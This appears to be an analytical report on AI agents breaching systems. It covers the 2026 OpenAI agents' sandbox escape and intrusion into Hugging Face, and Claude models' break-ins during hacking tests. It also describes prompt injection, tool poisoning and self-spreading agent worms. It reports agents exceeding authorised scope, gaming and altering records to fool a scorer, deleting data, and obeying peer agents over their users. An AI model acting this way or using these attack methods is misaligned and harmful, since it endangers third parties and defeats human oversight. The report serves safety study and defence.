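Many people think agents should be held to the same standard as a contractor, who would have no excuse for copying the card records after finding the ticket company's payment server unlocked. Anthropic has moved towards this position. In July it called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but it withdrew that reading in September after studying them further. It still believes that proper isolation would have prevented them, but adds that "Claude should behave appropriately when other layers fail." OpenAI also concluded that its incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop. AISI found that its faulty prompts did not fully explain what happened, because in some runs agents misbehaved even with the instructions they needed to solve the task properly.

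McKerchar accepts that a model's training and instructions have some security value as an extra layer. But wherever possible, he would prioritize deterministic controls, which work the same way whatever the model decides. AISI similarly says that good containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries". This seems right as engineering, because a company can check whether a network cable is plugged in far more easily than it can check what a model will do in an untested situation.

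Schneier argues that no amount of training will remove the problem, because people never state their goals completely. That makes isolation more important, but it also means the behaviour won't be limited to hacking tests. *AIs as Modern Genies*, by Schneier and Raghavan, describes an agent that ran into difficulty during a routine task in April and deleted a company's database and all of its backups. Narrower permissions might have saved the backups, but the agent would still have tried to do something its owner did not want.

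Schneier's position also gives little support to anyone who thinks the situation is under control. He calls access restrictions on powerful models, export controls, mandatory kill switches and pauses in research "futile", because similar models are or soon will be freely available. He would rather give defenders the best models. Hugging Face had to analyse the attack with a Chinese model because the leading American ones blocked the work.

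OpenAI's hundredfold reduction is the best evidence that ordinary safeguards help, but its value depends on how many agents are running. Suppose that one agent in 100 would break into something without those safeguards, and one in 10,000 with them. In a test with 30,000 agents, about three would still break into something. Three might be enough, given how quickly the July agents shared what they found.

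### Where the explanation could fail

Anthropic's new requirements for testers offer a fair test of this view. If agents kept breaking into outside systems from checked sandboxes, on solvable tasks with clear limits and live monitoring, it would be very hard to keep blaming careless testers. Another break-in from a badly configured sandbox would add little evidence either way.

The behaviour of OpenAI's agents in May already counts somewhat against this view. An agent in training was filling in a spreadsheet and could not open some linked files. Nobody had asked it to hack anything, but it tried to break through the package server to reach them, and failed. The task was impossible by accident, so one can still blame its design.

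The evidence from ordinary use has so far been more favourable to this view. AISI knows of no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from evaluations unrelated to hacking, and found no other incident as severe as its four. But an earlier, smaller search had missed one of the four, and the larger one relied on Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged. If a released model broke into a system while doing an ordinary job with its usual safeguards on, that would be stronger evidence against this view than any number of failed tests.

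## The view that human attackers are the nearer danger

On this view, people who compromise agents will do serious harm well before any model acts for itself. Many people want money, secrets and lasting access to other people's computers, and since 2025 they have been stealing through agent infrastructure. It is unclear whether any model has such goals. Attackers can also do a lot with an agent that is too weak to run a rogue deployment, because a person can supply the planning and patience it lacks.

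The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, which no human attacker directed, makes it hard to defend the claim that the danger from human attackers comes "well before" the danger from rogue models. It is still reasonable to claim that a thief is likely to do more damage with the same access, because thieves take things they can sell or use against their victims, while the July agents were after test scores. The companies that disclosed the main attacks by people don't compare them with the danger from rogue models, so their reports support this view only indirectly. Several of those companies also sell protection against such attacks.

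### How an agent's permissions help a thief

A model receives its user's request, a customer's complaint and a tool's description as one stretch of text, and it cannot reliably tell which parts are instructions. Prompt injection exploits this. In April 2025 the software developer Simon Willison wrote that models "will trust anything that can send them convincing sounding tokens", which exposes them to confused deputy attacks. A confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks that authority.

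At the ticket company, the fraudster can't open the payment database, but the agent can. If his complaint persuades the agent to send him other customers' records, each system along the way receives a valid request from an authorised user. He can do far more harm if the engineer gave the agent a token that covers every project instead of only one.

Errico and colleagues use Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for the three conditions that make such a theft possible: the agent can read private data, it reads material written by strangers, and it can send data out. Removing any one of them prevents the theft, though an attacker might still get the agent to delete something. But people keep connecting agents to more systems. Errico and colleagues describe a product manager who connects an agent to a data warehouse, two project trackers, email and a customer support system. Instructions hidden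 in any of the five could make the agent take data from any of the other four, which makes 20 possible routes. The manager can set up all of them without an engineer reviewing any.

Coding agents are exposed even without such connections. Trent (2026) points out in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* that these agents inherit the privileges of the developer who runs them and load files, plug-ins and packages that strangers wrote.

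The Model Context Protocol has changed since Errico and colleagues described it. Its largest revision, released on 28 July 2026, introduced new rules for authorising access. Kale (2026), who has built agent systems on the protocol for two years, argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that the revision shifts the job of enforcing security from the protocol to the developers who use it. If that is right, security will probably remain as uneven across tool servers as it was in 2025.

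### How often hidden instructions work

A three-week contest with $40,000 in prizes, run by the security company Gray Swan with several AI developers and government institutes, gives some idea of how likely human attackers are to succeed. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models in 41 invented scenarios. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email, and the attacker controls the text of a marketing message in the inbox. The attacker had to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. In 34 of the scenarios, the agent's final answer also had to give no sign that anything was wrong, because users usually look only at that answer.

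About 3% of the attempts succeeded. The rate ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced both. If each attempt succeeded independently at those rates, an attacker would need about 138 attempts for an even chance of hijacking the Claude model and about eight for the Gemini model.

The contestants had an advantage over real attackers because they could read the whole conversation before writing their message and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single message, not an estimate of how often real attacks happen. But a real attacker can put the same text in front of thousands of agents at almost no cost, so even a 0.5% success rate could be worthwhile.

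Hidden instructions already appear on ordinary web pages. Khodayari and Acharya (2026) found in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* that a small number of templates account for most of them. Many have little to do with theft and instead try to stop AI systems from copying a site's content, find out whether a visitor is a bot, or improve somebody's reputation. A count of hidden instructions would therefore greatly overstate the number of attempted thefts.

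Researchers also keep finding new ways to hijack agents. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that four research teams hijacked agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. One attack went through Claude's browser extension and another through an agent's stored memory. In October, Fadilpašić (2026), in *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*, reported that a planted instruction file had led coding agents to run malware.

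### Poisoned tools and plug-ins

An attacker who can get his own tool installed doesn't have to wait for an agent to read a malicious web page. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification*, published on 1 April 2025, called one version of this attack "tool poisoning". Every tool comes with a description of what it does. The model reads the whole description, but the user often sees only a short summary, so an attacker can hide instructions to the model in the rest.

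Researchers at Invariant Labs gave Cursor, a popular coding agent, a tool that was supposed to add two numbers, and the agent sent them the user's private login keys and a settings file that often contains other credentials. Cursor asked the user for permission, but the request didn't show what the agent was about to send. In another experiment, the researchers connected an agent to a trusted email tool and a malicious one. The agent used only the trusted tool, but it sent every email to the attacker, even when the user had named someone else. These were laboratory demonstrations, and Invariant Labs reported no victims.

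The malicious tool server that appeared that September, impersonating Postmark, had real users. Its own code sent the attacker a copy of each email, so the attack didn't depend on fooling the model. The agent's messages still arrived, and nothing looked wrong. Postmark said it had nothing to do with the package.

It is hard to tell how many people the rogue Postmark-MCP package affected. Koi, the security company that discovered it, counted 1,500 downloads a week. It guessed that a fifth of these were in active use, each at a different organisation sending 10 to 50 emails a day. That gives 300 organisations and 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day, but Koi measured only the downloads. Paubox, an email security company, gives a total of 1,643 downloads before the package was removed. Koi stresses that developers had come to trust the package over 15 clean versions. But according to ThaiCERT's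 *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025), the developer uploaded it on 15 September and released the malicious version on 17 September, which would have left two days for that trust to develop.

Checking a tool only at installation gives no protection against a later version. Invariant Labs recommended pinning, which means accepting only the exact version that someone has reviewed. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* describes a flaw, revealed in September 2026, that kept pinning from working properly in four of the most widely used coding agents: Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. An attacker could replace a trusted plug-in with a malicious one without the user doing anything, even at a company that had pinned every plug-in. Plug-in stores couldn't fix the flaw, so users had to update the agents.

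### Thefts through package stores

The best-documented theft involving agents on victims' machines took place on 26 August 2025. Attackers stole the credential for publishing Nx, a widely used set of programming tools, to the npm registry, then released malicious versions of its packages. According to the company's account, *S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner, 2025), the packages had about six million installs a week, and the malicious versions were available for four hours.

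The malware collected credentials from developers' computers and posted them publicly on GitHub, a site where programmers store code. *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, by Wiz, a security company that helped with the response, found that more than 1,700 users had credentials leaked this way. The attackers then used some of the stolen credentials to make over 6,700 private code repositories public.

The malware was new in that it looked for AI tools on the victim's computer and prompted them to search for sensitive files. This worked rather badly. About half the victims had such a tool installed, Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests, and many other searches covered the wrong folder. In Wiz's sample, the AI step succeeded in under a quarter of cases and produced fewer than 100 working secrets, compared with more than 2,000 in the attack as a whole, where ordinary code did most of the stealing.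 But the attackers rewrote their prompt twice within those few hours, so they seem to have thought it worth improving. The models of August 2025 were also much weaker than today's.

A theft through Hugging Face in May 2026 didn't require an AI agent. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), by the security company HiddenLayer, describes a repository that imitated a real OpenAI release and included instructions to run a file. On Windows, the file installed a program that stole passwords, login sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. The repository reached the top of the site's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, though HiddenLayer thinks that figure was almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that had liked the repository, all but ten had names that looked automatically generated. Nobody knows how many people ran the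 file. Agents also download from such sites, where a place on the trending list evidently doesn't mean that anyone has checked the code.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that a group was using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the campaign and closed accounts as it found them.

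These attackers used Claude through their own accounts rather than hijacking someone else's agent. They misled it about the purpose of the work and connected it to standard hacking tools through MCP servers. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the major steps, such as moving from exploring a network to attacking it. In one example, Claude worked on a stolen database for 2 to 6 hours, and a person then spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results and deciding what to take.

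Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up, such as credentials that did not work, so the attackers had to check all its results. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The obstacle is probably smaller now, because the July 2026 agents got into Hugging Face with nobody checking their work.

This campaign is the strongest evidence for the view that human attackers are the nearer danger. A government gained access to important targets with a model that, as far as anyone knows, had no plans of its own. People did only 10 to 20% of the work, and most of that was deciding what to do next. A model with its own reasons to break in would have had to do that part as well.

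### From theft to loss of control

These cases show that the routes exist and are poorly guarded, but not that a model would use them on its own initiative, because a person chose the goal in each case. In METR's terms, they are evidence of opportunity and, to some extent, means, but not of motive.

A hijacked agent is too obedient and does what a stranger tells it, which is nearly the opposite of a scheming agent's fault. Training a model to ignore strangers' instructions would make it much harder to hijack, but would not address any aims of its own. A developer could therefore reduce the success rate of prompt injection attacks to zero and still learn very little about the risk of a rogue deployment.

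Attacks by people might still contribute to loss of control in two ways. A misaligned agent could use openings that the attackers have left, or the attackers' instructions could spread from agent to agent until nobody could stop them.

### Openings that people leave behind

Stolen credentials work for anyone who has them, and after the Nx attack thousands were on public web pages, where an agent with an internet connection could have read them as easily as a person could. GitHub took the pages down, but Wiz found that almost 90% of the leaked GitHub credentials still worked more than 24 hours later. If that held for all 1,700 users, about 1,500 people's accounts were open to anyone who had kept a copy. GitHub then cancelled the credentials in bulk, which left about 5% working. On npm, over 40% of the leaked credentials were still valid when Wiz published its analysis. Most of the secrets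 the AI tools found were for AI services and cloud platforms, which a rogue deployment would need in order to run.

Some openings can't be passed on like this. The Postmark server sent its copies of emails to one person's address, so an agent that found it would have gained nothing. The espionage group's back doors would have been more useful to an agent, and Anthropic saw signs that the group had handed its access to other teams.

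Agents are publicly known to use openings left by carelessness, such as the published Hugging Face credentials and the Modal customer's program that OpenAI's agents used in July 2026. An agent looking for a way in would have no obvious reason to treat openings left by an attacker differently. But none of the disclosures of the Nx, Postmark, Hugging Face and espionage attacks reports that an agent later made its own use of what the attackers left behind. Such a case might be easy to miss, because investigators who found an attacker's back door in use would naturally suspect the attacker who installed it.

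Developers could test whether agents tend to use stolen credentials without waiting for an incident. Security teams already plant fake credentials that raise an alarm when somebody uses them. A developer could plant some where its agents work, make them look like the remains of an old break-in, and count how many agents try them while doing ordinary tasks. Thefts by people can't measure this tendency in agents.

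### Instructions that spread between agents

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. AI agents make possible a worm made of text, which an agent reads, follows as instructions, and passes on to other agents. According to *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026), *Morris II* was an early demonstration that used AI email assistants, and *Prompt Infection* did the same with models that talk to each other directly. The 2026 paper describes a newer worm that spreads between different makes of agent through the files they store and later read back, without anyone having to click on anything.

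Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, give the most detailed figures. They built a worm for OpenClaw, an open-source agent with more than 40,000 active installations, and tested it on an isolated network with five different models. A single message could start the infection. The infected agent then kept the text through restarts and sent it to each new agent it encountered. The worm succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials, and in 82% of the trials where it arrived as a plug-in. It spread over as many as five steps. It stopped mostly because the models garbled the text as they passed it on.

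An infection rate of 63% is high because agents often share group chats, where one agent can infect several others. Passed along a single line of agents, the text would survive five steps only about 10% of the time (0.63<sup>5</sup>). But if each infected agent meets *k* uninfected agents and infects each with probability *s*, it produces *R* = *ks* new infections on average. The worm grows as long as *R* is above one, so with *s* at 0.63, two contacts are enough. If a fraction *f* of the agents are immune, *R* = *ks*(1 − *f*), and with ten contacts each, about 84% of agents would have to be immune before the worm began to die out. These figures assume that the laboratory rate holds in real use and that the text doesn't degrade, so they are probably too pessimistic.

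Zhang and colleagues found that OpenClaw's built-in sandbox stopped the worm completely. But none of the public agent configurations they examined had switched on the controls that would have stopped it from spreading.

A worm of this kind would run on whichever model each infected agent's owner had chosen, at the owner's expense, and would not carry any model weights itself. It would be weaker than a model that copies itself, since it would be only as capable as the agents it reached. But it would get computing power and some persistence without having to move an enormous file or pay for chips. An AI developer that recognised the worm's text could block it for everyone using its models, but nobody could do that for agents running freely available models on their owners' machines. If the worm's author also lost track of it, it might for a time be outside anyone's control, even though a person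 had started it.

There is no known case of a misaligned agent starting such a worm. Zhang and colleagues wrote theirs and gave it its goal. The closest public evidence is that agents planted hidden instructions during AISI's tests and that the July agents took goals from one another, but the instructions did not copy themselves from one owner's agents to the next in either case.

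## Do agents break into systems without being told to? The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents had instructions to hack software in a test called ExploitGym, but not to hack Hugging Face. In the test, each agent gets a piece of software with a particular flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden flag. According to Greenblatt and his fellow investigators, the instructions made clear that an agent should use only the intended flaw and would fail if it got the flag another way. Hundreds of agents left their sandboxes, contacted one another and entered another company's systems, though no person had told them to do any of these things.

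Most of what the public knows comes from two reports published on 26 August. OpenAI's technical report covers events from April to July and their causes. The report by METR and Redwood Research covers how the agents behaved, mostly between 7 and 13 July. Neither gives the exact prompt. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI left it out, so outsiders can't check whether it mentioned other companies' systems.

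### A missing file

The incident began during work unrelated to hacking. Fortune (2026) reported that two OpenAI employees traced it to 7 May, when the company was testing an unreleased model. The timeline in the technical report starts earlier, on 20 April, when agents first wrote a file to the package server.

On 12 May, a few days after the spreadsheet agent tried and failed to get out through the same server, another agent in training needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It reasoned that an agent working elsewhere might have the file, so it left a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents found notes like this and began leaving their own. They could do this without breaking into anything because the shared credential they used to fetch packages also let them write to the server.

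By 26 May, agents had found a way to reach the internet through the package server, partly by using information from these notes. On the same day, agents in an unrelated piece of research got online by another route. They found six Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally made public, and used them to create a repository on the site and set up a relay for web traffic. They seem to have been looking for one particular file.

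OpenAI has no evidence that this episode led to the July attack, which came more than six weeks later. But the episode was itself a small break-in, since nobody had given the agents those accounts. A team at OpenAI noticed some of the agents' activity in late May, though the leaders who later handled the security response did not grasp what it meant.

On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator access to the package server and created their own accounts to keep it. They used the server so heavily that it failed on 4 July. OpenAI found the intrusion, rebuilt the server and restarted its tests on 7 July. The rebuild also erased the agents' notes.

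### Four days of collaboration

Agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July. By that evening they had a new message board, and a second one soon became far more popular. An agent that had concluded its task was impossible started the second board at about 23:00 UTC by asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files.

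About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, but only with the hacking filters that were switched off here. One GPT-5.6 agent ran its own commands on a Hugging Face machine, and another read ten protected rows from a dataset. So the behaviour also occurred in a released model, even if the research model did most of the damage.

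The agents soon organised themselves. Greenblatt and his colleagues estimate that one agent sent about a tenth of the work assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents they picked at random, nine had received work from it, either directly or through other agents. The agents settled on words for claiming a job, asking others to wait and vetoing a plan. By 13 July, some were signing their messages cryptographically because one agent had accidentally impersonated another.

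The agents were good at sharing discoveries but often got in one another's way. One agent proposed a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and none did so in time. Another complained that the others had ignored its requests to pause.

### Inside Hugging Face

On 9 July, agents took over the program that a Modal customer had left open, which gave them a base outside OpenAI. The next morning, an agent found the 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials and posted them on the board. Early on 11 July, the same agent used those credentials to obtain files from Hugging Face's live systems, and the files contained some of the company's own credentials. Hundreds of agents then dropped other projects to join in.

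That afternoon, an agent ran its own commands on a Hugging Face worker, one of the programs that process datasets for the live site. Less than 13 hours later, the agents had administrator access across several clusters, which are groups of machines managed together. They ran commands on 41 workers in total. They copied private data, including a 731-megabyte file from a user's account, and collected credentials for databases, cloud services and the company's internal messaging system.

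At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators had identified as the main coordinators of the attack. Nobody has publicly explained why. The investigators think an outside process probably ended the runs, because the agents had not been discussing a time when many of their budgets would run out together.

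The attack slowed after its coordinators were stopped, but the files and credentials on the board let other agents continue it. Almost a day later, the remaining agents downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories. They also altered a private repository and proposed a change to its code, which never reached the live site. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

### Back to OpenAI's systems

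On 13 July, agents also regained administrator access to OpenAI's package server. Six days later, agents running on a different research model used keys that earlier agents had left behind and went much further, becoming administrators of a research cluster that supported the company's sandboxes.

From there, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. They also opened connections that could have exposed a limited part of the company's internal systems to the internet. An alert that day led OpenAI to the agents, and on 20 July it linked them to the attack on Hugging Face.

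The agents were still working on the test. OpenAI's timeline records that at 17:34 on 19 July, after agents had taken over part of the test environment, one of them captured a flag by solving the intended challenge. Three minutes later, staff began stopping the runs.

OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products. It did disrupt the company's research. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI paused some work on its models and delayed the release of the next one, Astra.

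### Did the agents seek model weights?

Neither report describes an agent looking for, reaching or moving model weights. OpenAI's references to agents taking data out are to Hugging Face's datasets, code and credentials, and a signing key for OpenAI's own package server. OpenAI mentions weights only when describing what it did afterwards. By 23 July it had locked down the weights of the research model's family. It later moved them to restricted storage, removed the copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys.

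A careful company would take these precautions whether or not an agent had come close to the weights, so they are not evidence either way. OpenAI does not say that the weights were out of reach, or whether any of the 956 secrets would have given access to the place where it stored the weights.

There is still some reason to doubt that the agents tried. They wrote openly to one another about what they wanted, and weights would not have helped them pass ExploitGym. But this argument applies much more strongly to the agents on the July board than to those of 19 July, whose reasoning the investigators never saw.

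### Impossible tasks and long budgets

OpenAI has good evidence that hard tasks helped to cause the incident. Before July, none of its models had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Those tasks are 22% of the test, but they accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. A task that no model had solved was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved:

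(0.93 ÷ 198) / (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47.

The effect of a task's difficulty is hard to separate from the effect of the run's length, so this doesn't mean that an impossible task makes an agent 47 times as likely to cheat. An agent that can't solve its task keeps searching after others have finished, which gives it longer to find the board. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to use the board when allowed to reason for longer, and it had given some of them far more reasoning than its customers can buy.

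The test's builders estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks are impossible by the intended route. This may be consistent with the 22%, because OpenAI's scorer accepted any correct flag and models may have "solved" some of those tasks another way.

### What training had taught them

Much software fails at impossible tasks without attacking anyone, but OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI found that the training had also rewarded the model for cheating.

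In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It got into the environment that held the original, copied it and received a high reward. In another task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on a practice social media site that offered no way to set the time. It took full control of its test machine, changed the time and was also rewarded. Agents probed the systems around them more and more during one of the training runs that produced the research model.

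OpenAI thinks agents began leaving notes for a similar reason. It trains its models to divide work through an official collaboration tool. In rare cases, agents without the tool improvised a channel, and training then reinforced this. In the training run that OpenAI examined, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but the more serious kind, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply.

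This may explain why rebuilding the package server helped so little. The research model had been in training while the first board existed, so erasing the notes did not remove what it might have learned from using them. The written reasoning of the agent that started the main July board gives this explanation only modest support, because it suggests that the agent was searching the server for useful code and only gradually realised it could leave messages there. However, a model may not recall the source of a habit it learned in training, so the habit need not appear in its reasoning as a memory.

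The agents also took goals from one another. OpenAI describes an agent that aimed to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems but recognised that its task did not cover this, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated the message as authorisation and went ahead. This resembles prompt injection, except that no human attacker had planted the instruction. The agents could have led each other into an attack even if both were honest about what they were doing.

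OpenAI now plans to reward models for recognising a broken task and stopping, and to train them to distrust instructions from agents with no authority to issue them. Both measures address causes OpenAI found, but neither would help much if training kept rewarding new ways to cheat that nobody had noticed.

### Joining an attack they knew was out of scope

The agents often recognised that what they were doing was unintended, rather than mistaking Hugging Face for part of the test. Investigators found this by checking between 10 and 30 records of the agents' reasoning. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that attacking outside systems went beyond its task, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

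A few agents refused. One called the activity on the board "clearly unethical" and declined to take part. Another agent proposed emailing a real researcher to ask for access to a dataset, but a second agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get access. The first agent complied. This objection was strange given how few qualms the agents had about breaking into a company's servers, but it suggests that some of their safety training still worked.

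No agent told a human, although a search of all the records found between three and six that considered it. Some decided that reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to do it. An obvious channel for reporting problems might have helped, though nobody has tried this with these models.

Most of the agents were trying to satisfy the test's automated scorer. Greenblatt writes that within four hours, agents had developed a way to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected the scorer to also check how they got the flag. They aimed to find out how the scorer worked by looking at other test material on Hugging Face. Many agents also tried to alter the records of their actions to get past the scorer, and some small experiments like this succeeded.

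The investigators looked at the reasons 100 agents gave for joining the attack during its busiest hour. Agents could give several reasons, and 97 mentioned an interest in the scorer, 89 mentioned wanting solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 mentioned wanting infrastructure or credentials that they could share. In 25 cases, another agent had assigned the work or the agents had divided it up among themselves.

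OpenAI's technical report puts more weight on the search for solutions as a motive. The investigators counted that search as the main motive for about 30% of these agents, and the scorer as the main motive for about 60%. But OpenAI agrees that most of the agents already had the right flag. Its version of the scorer did not check how they had obtained it. These agents could have submitted their answers on 9 July and passed, so they gained nothing by attacking Hugging Face.

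### How far to trust the investigation

OpenAI chose which dates the outside investigators could examine and agreed a list of seven questions with them. The list left out how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the intrusion went and how the behaviour arose in training. The public therefore has to rely on OpenAI for most of what it knows about the causes. CrowdStrike, a security company that OpenAI engaged, helped validate key findings. METR and Redwood did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, and checking its claims was not part of their job.

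The investigators visited OpenAI's premises three times, for six days in total. On the first two visits they had records from only about 285 agents, which later turned out to cover roughly 30% of the relevant activity. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied more records, bringing the total to about 1,300 agents. The investigators believe these capture a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The extra records changed their understanding considerably. For example, they had thought the name of the most important coordinating agent referred to a phase of some project.

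OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, and it limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The investigators state that, except where noted, nothing important to their conclusions was left out. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also admit that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

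They needed the free access because there was far too much for three people to read. A single record could run to millions of tokens, the small pieces of text a model processes. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, did much of the analysis and wrote well over a thousand pages about it. It overlooked a large amount of data when making an early graph, and it invented differences between two sets of records. In one case it described an agent's malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that it was malicious. The investigators noticed no deliberate deception but weren't confident they would have caught it.

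These problems affect some findings more than others. A plain text search found 1,196 records of agents that had used the board, which agrees with the figure of about 1,200. The figure of about 700 attackers depends on GPT-5.6 Sol's judgement of what counted as taking part. The counts of motives also depend on its judgement, and the investigators had no time to check them closely. The break-in is not in doubt, because Hugging Face detected and disclosed it before anyone knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

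The investigators could not run the main model or analyse its training data. In late July, just before OpenAI agreed to the investigation, METR had called for outside experts to be able to do both with the models involved, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR had already counted 44 cases of agents doing things their users did not want, escaping from tests or making up results.

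### What each view can claim

People who see weak infrastructure as a route to loss of control can point out that the agents started with little more than permission to install software packages and gained administrator access at two companies with no human directing them. Most of the agents seem to have stayed out of the attack because they lacked the opportunity. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, and even if there were only 20,000, at most 6% found the board. But of the 533 that had been active on it for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined the attack. This comparison slightly overstates the role of opportunity, because agents that were already looking for ways to cheat were the most likely to find the board.

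The incident provides less support for claims about what would have happened next. On the public evidence, it was a very large but contained breach rather than a lasting rogue deployment. OpenAI had started the agents itself and could end their runs, and neither report shows the agents setting up a copy of the model elsewhere.

People who blame ordinary security failures can point to a familiar remedy for nearly every step, including using separate credentials for each job, isolating the package server's users from one another and installing updates promptly. OpenAI concludes that such basics "remain as vital as ever". This explanation is weaker for the previously unknown flaws in both companies' software. It also doesn't explain why the agents in May, which were doing unrelated work, began to use other people's credentials, though better security would probably have stopped them.

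The incident provides the least evidence on whether human attackers are the more immediate danger, because none took part. It does show what they could do with agents like these. OpenAI expects attackers to build groups of such agents deliberately and calls this "a credible near-term threat". People did part of the hacking in the 2025 espionage campaign but none of it in the July 2026 incident. This change makes agents more useful to attackers, but it also removes one reason to think a model would need an attacker's help.

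## Do models want to escape, or only to finish the task?

Greenblatt and his fellow investigators found that the agents that attacked Hugging Face mostly wanted to trick an automated scorer. The three views differ most on whether agents elsewhere have had larger aims, because the answer determines what a remedy has to do. If a model breaks into systems only to finish its task, its developer can give it solvable tasks, train it to accept failure and tell it clearly what is off limits. A model that wanted to escape its developer might treat those measures as obstacles, or behave well until it saw a good chance to escape.

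Investigators can only infer a model's motives. They can read what the model wrote while it worked, but they have learned more by changing its circumstances and seeing whether it acts differently.

### Four break-ins by Claude models

In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models got into other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The incidents involved four models and seven runs. In each run, an agent worked alone for roughly 10 to 34 hours, looking for a hidden flag on a fictional company's machines. Anthropic had wrongly told the agents that they had no internet access.

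The earliest incident, in January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The agent accidentally made its own target unreachable, realised that it could no longer solve the task and tried to quit. The quit command failed because of a bug in the test software. Over the rest of the run, the agent tried to quit seven more times, but it also gained administrator access to a stranger's machine, collected more credentials and read one person's personal information. It stopped when its budget ran out.

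Claude Opus 4.7 accounted for four of the seven runs, all against the real company that shared a name with the fictional target. The model recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. In one run, it deleted a user's account.

The third model was an internal research model about as capable as Claude Mythos 5. Its target, a test machine, shut down on schedule after 24 hours. The model searched for the machine and spent a long time testing whether the internet it had reached was real. It concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet, then broke into an unrelated company's system. It stopped after recognising a real company's name.

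Anthropic is most worried about Mythos 5. The model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public store that most Python software comes from, for its fictional target to install. Fifteen outside systems installed it instead. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to get into a real security company's database. PyPI removed the package within an hour, and the run ended while the model was preparing another. The model had also tried to get money, but only to pay for a phone number it needed to register an account.

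Anthropic blames biased reasoning, where a model reads evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve a task even when this could cause harm. It found no sign that any of the models had a goal beyond the task, coordinated with other agents or tried to evade oversight.

This is a company's judgement of its own models. METR agreed to investigate the incidents independently, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts and Anthropic's staff, but it had not published its findings by early December. A METR review from October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), can't replace that investigation because it relied solely on a risk report that Anthropic had written. Later reviews should have more evidence, because Anthropic is giving METR's researchers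 the same access to internal systems as its employees, according to *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026).

### Replaying the decisions

To find out what had driven the models, Anthropic used a method called resampling. Researchers cut off the record of a run just before a harmful step. They change one thing, such as by adding a sign that the target is real, and have the model continue from there many times. Another model then counts how often the harmful step occurs. If the rate is the same with and without the change, the model's decision probably didn't depend on that piece of information.

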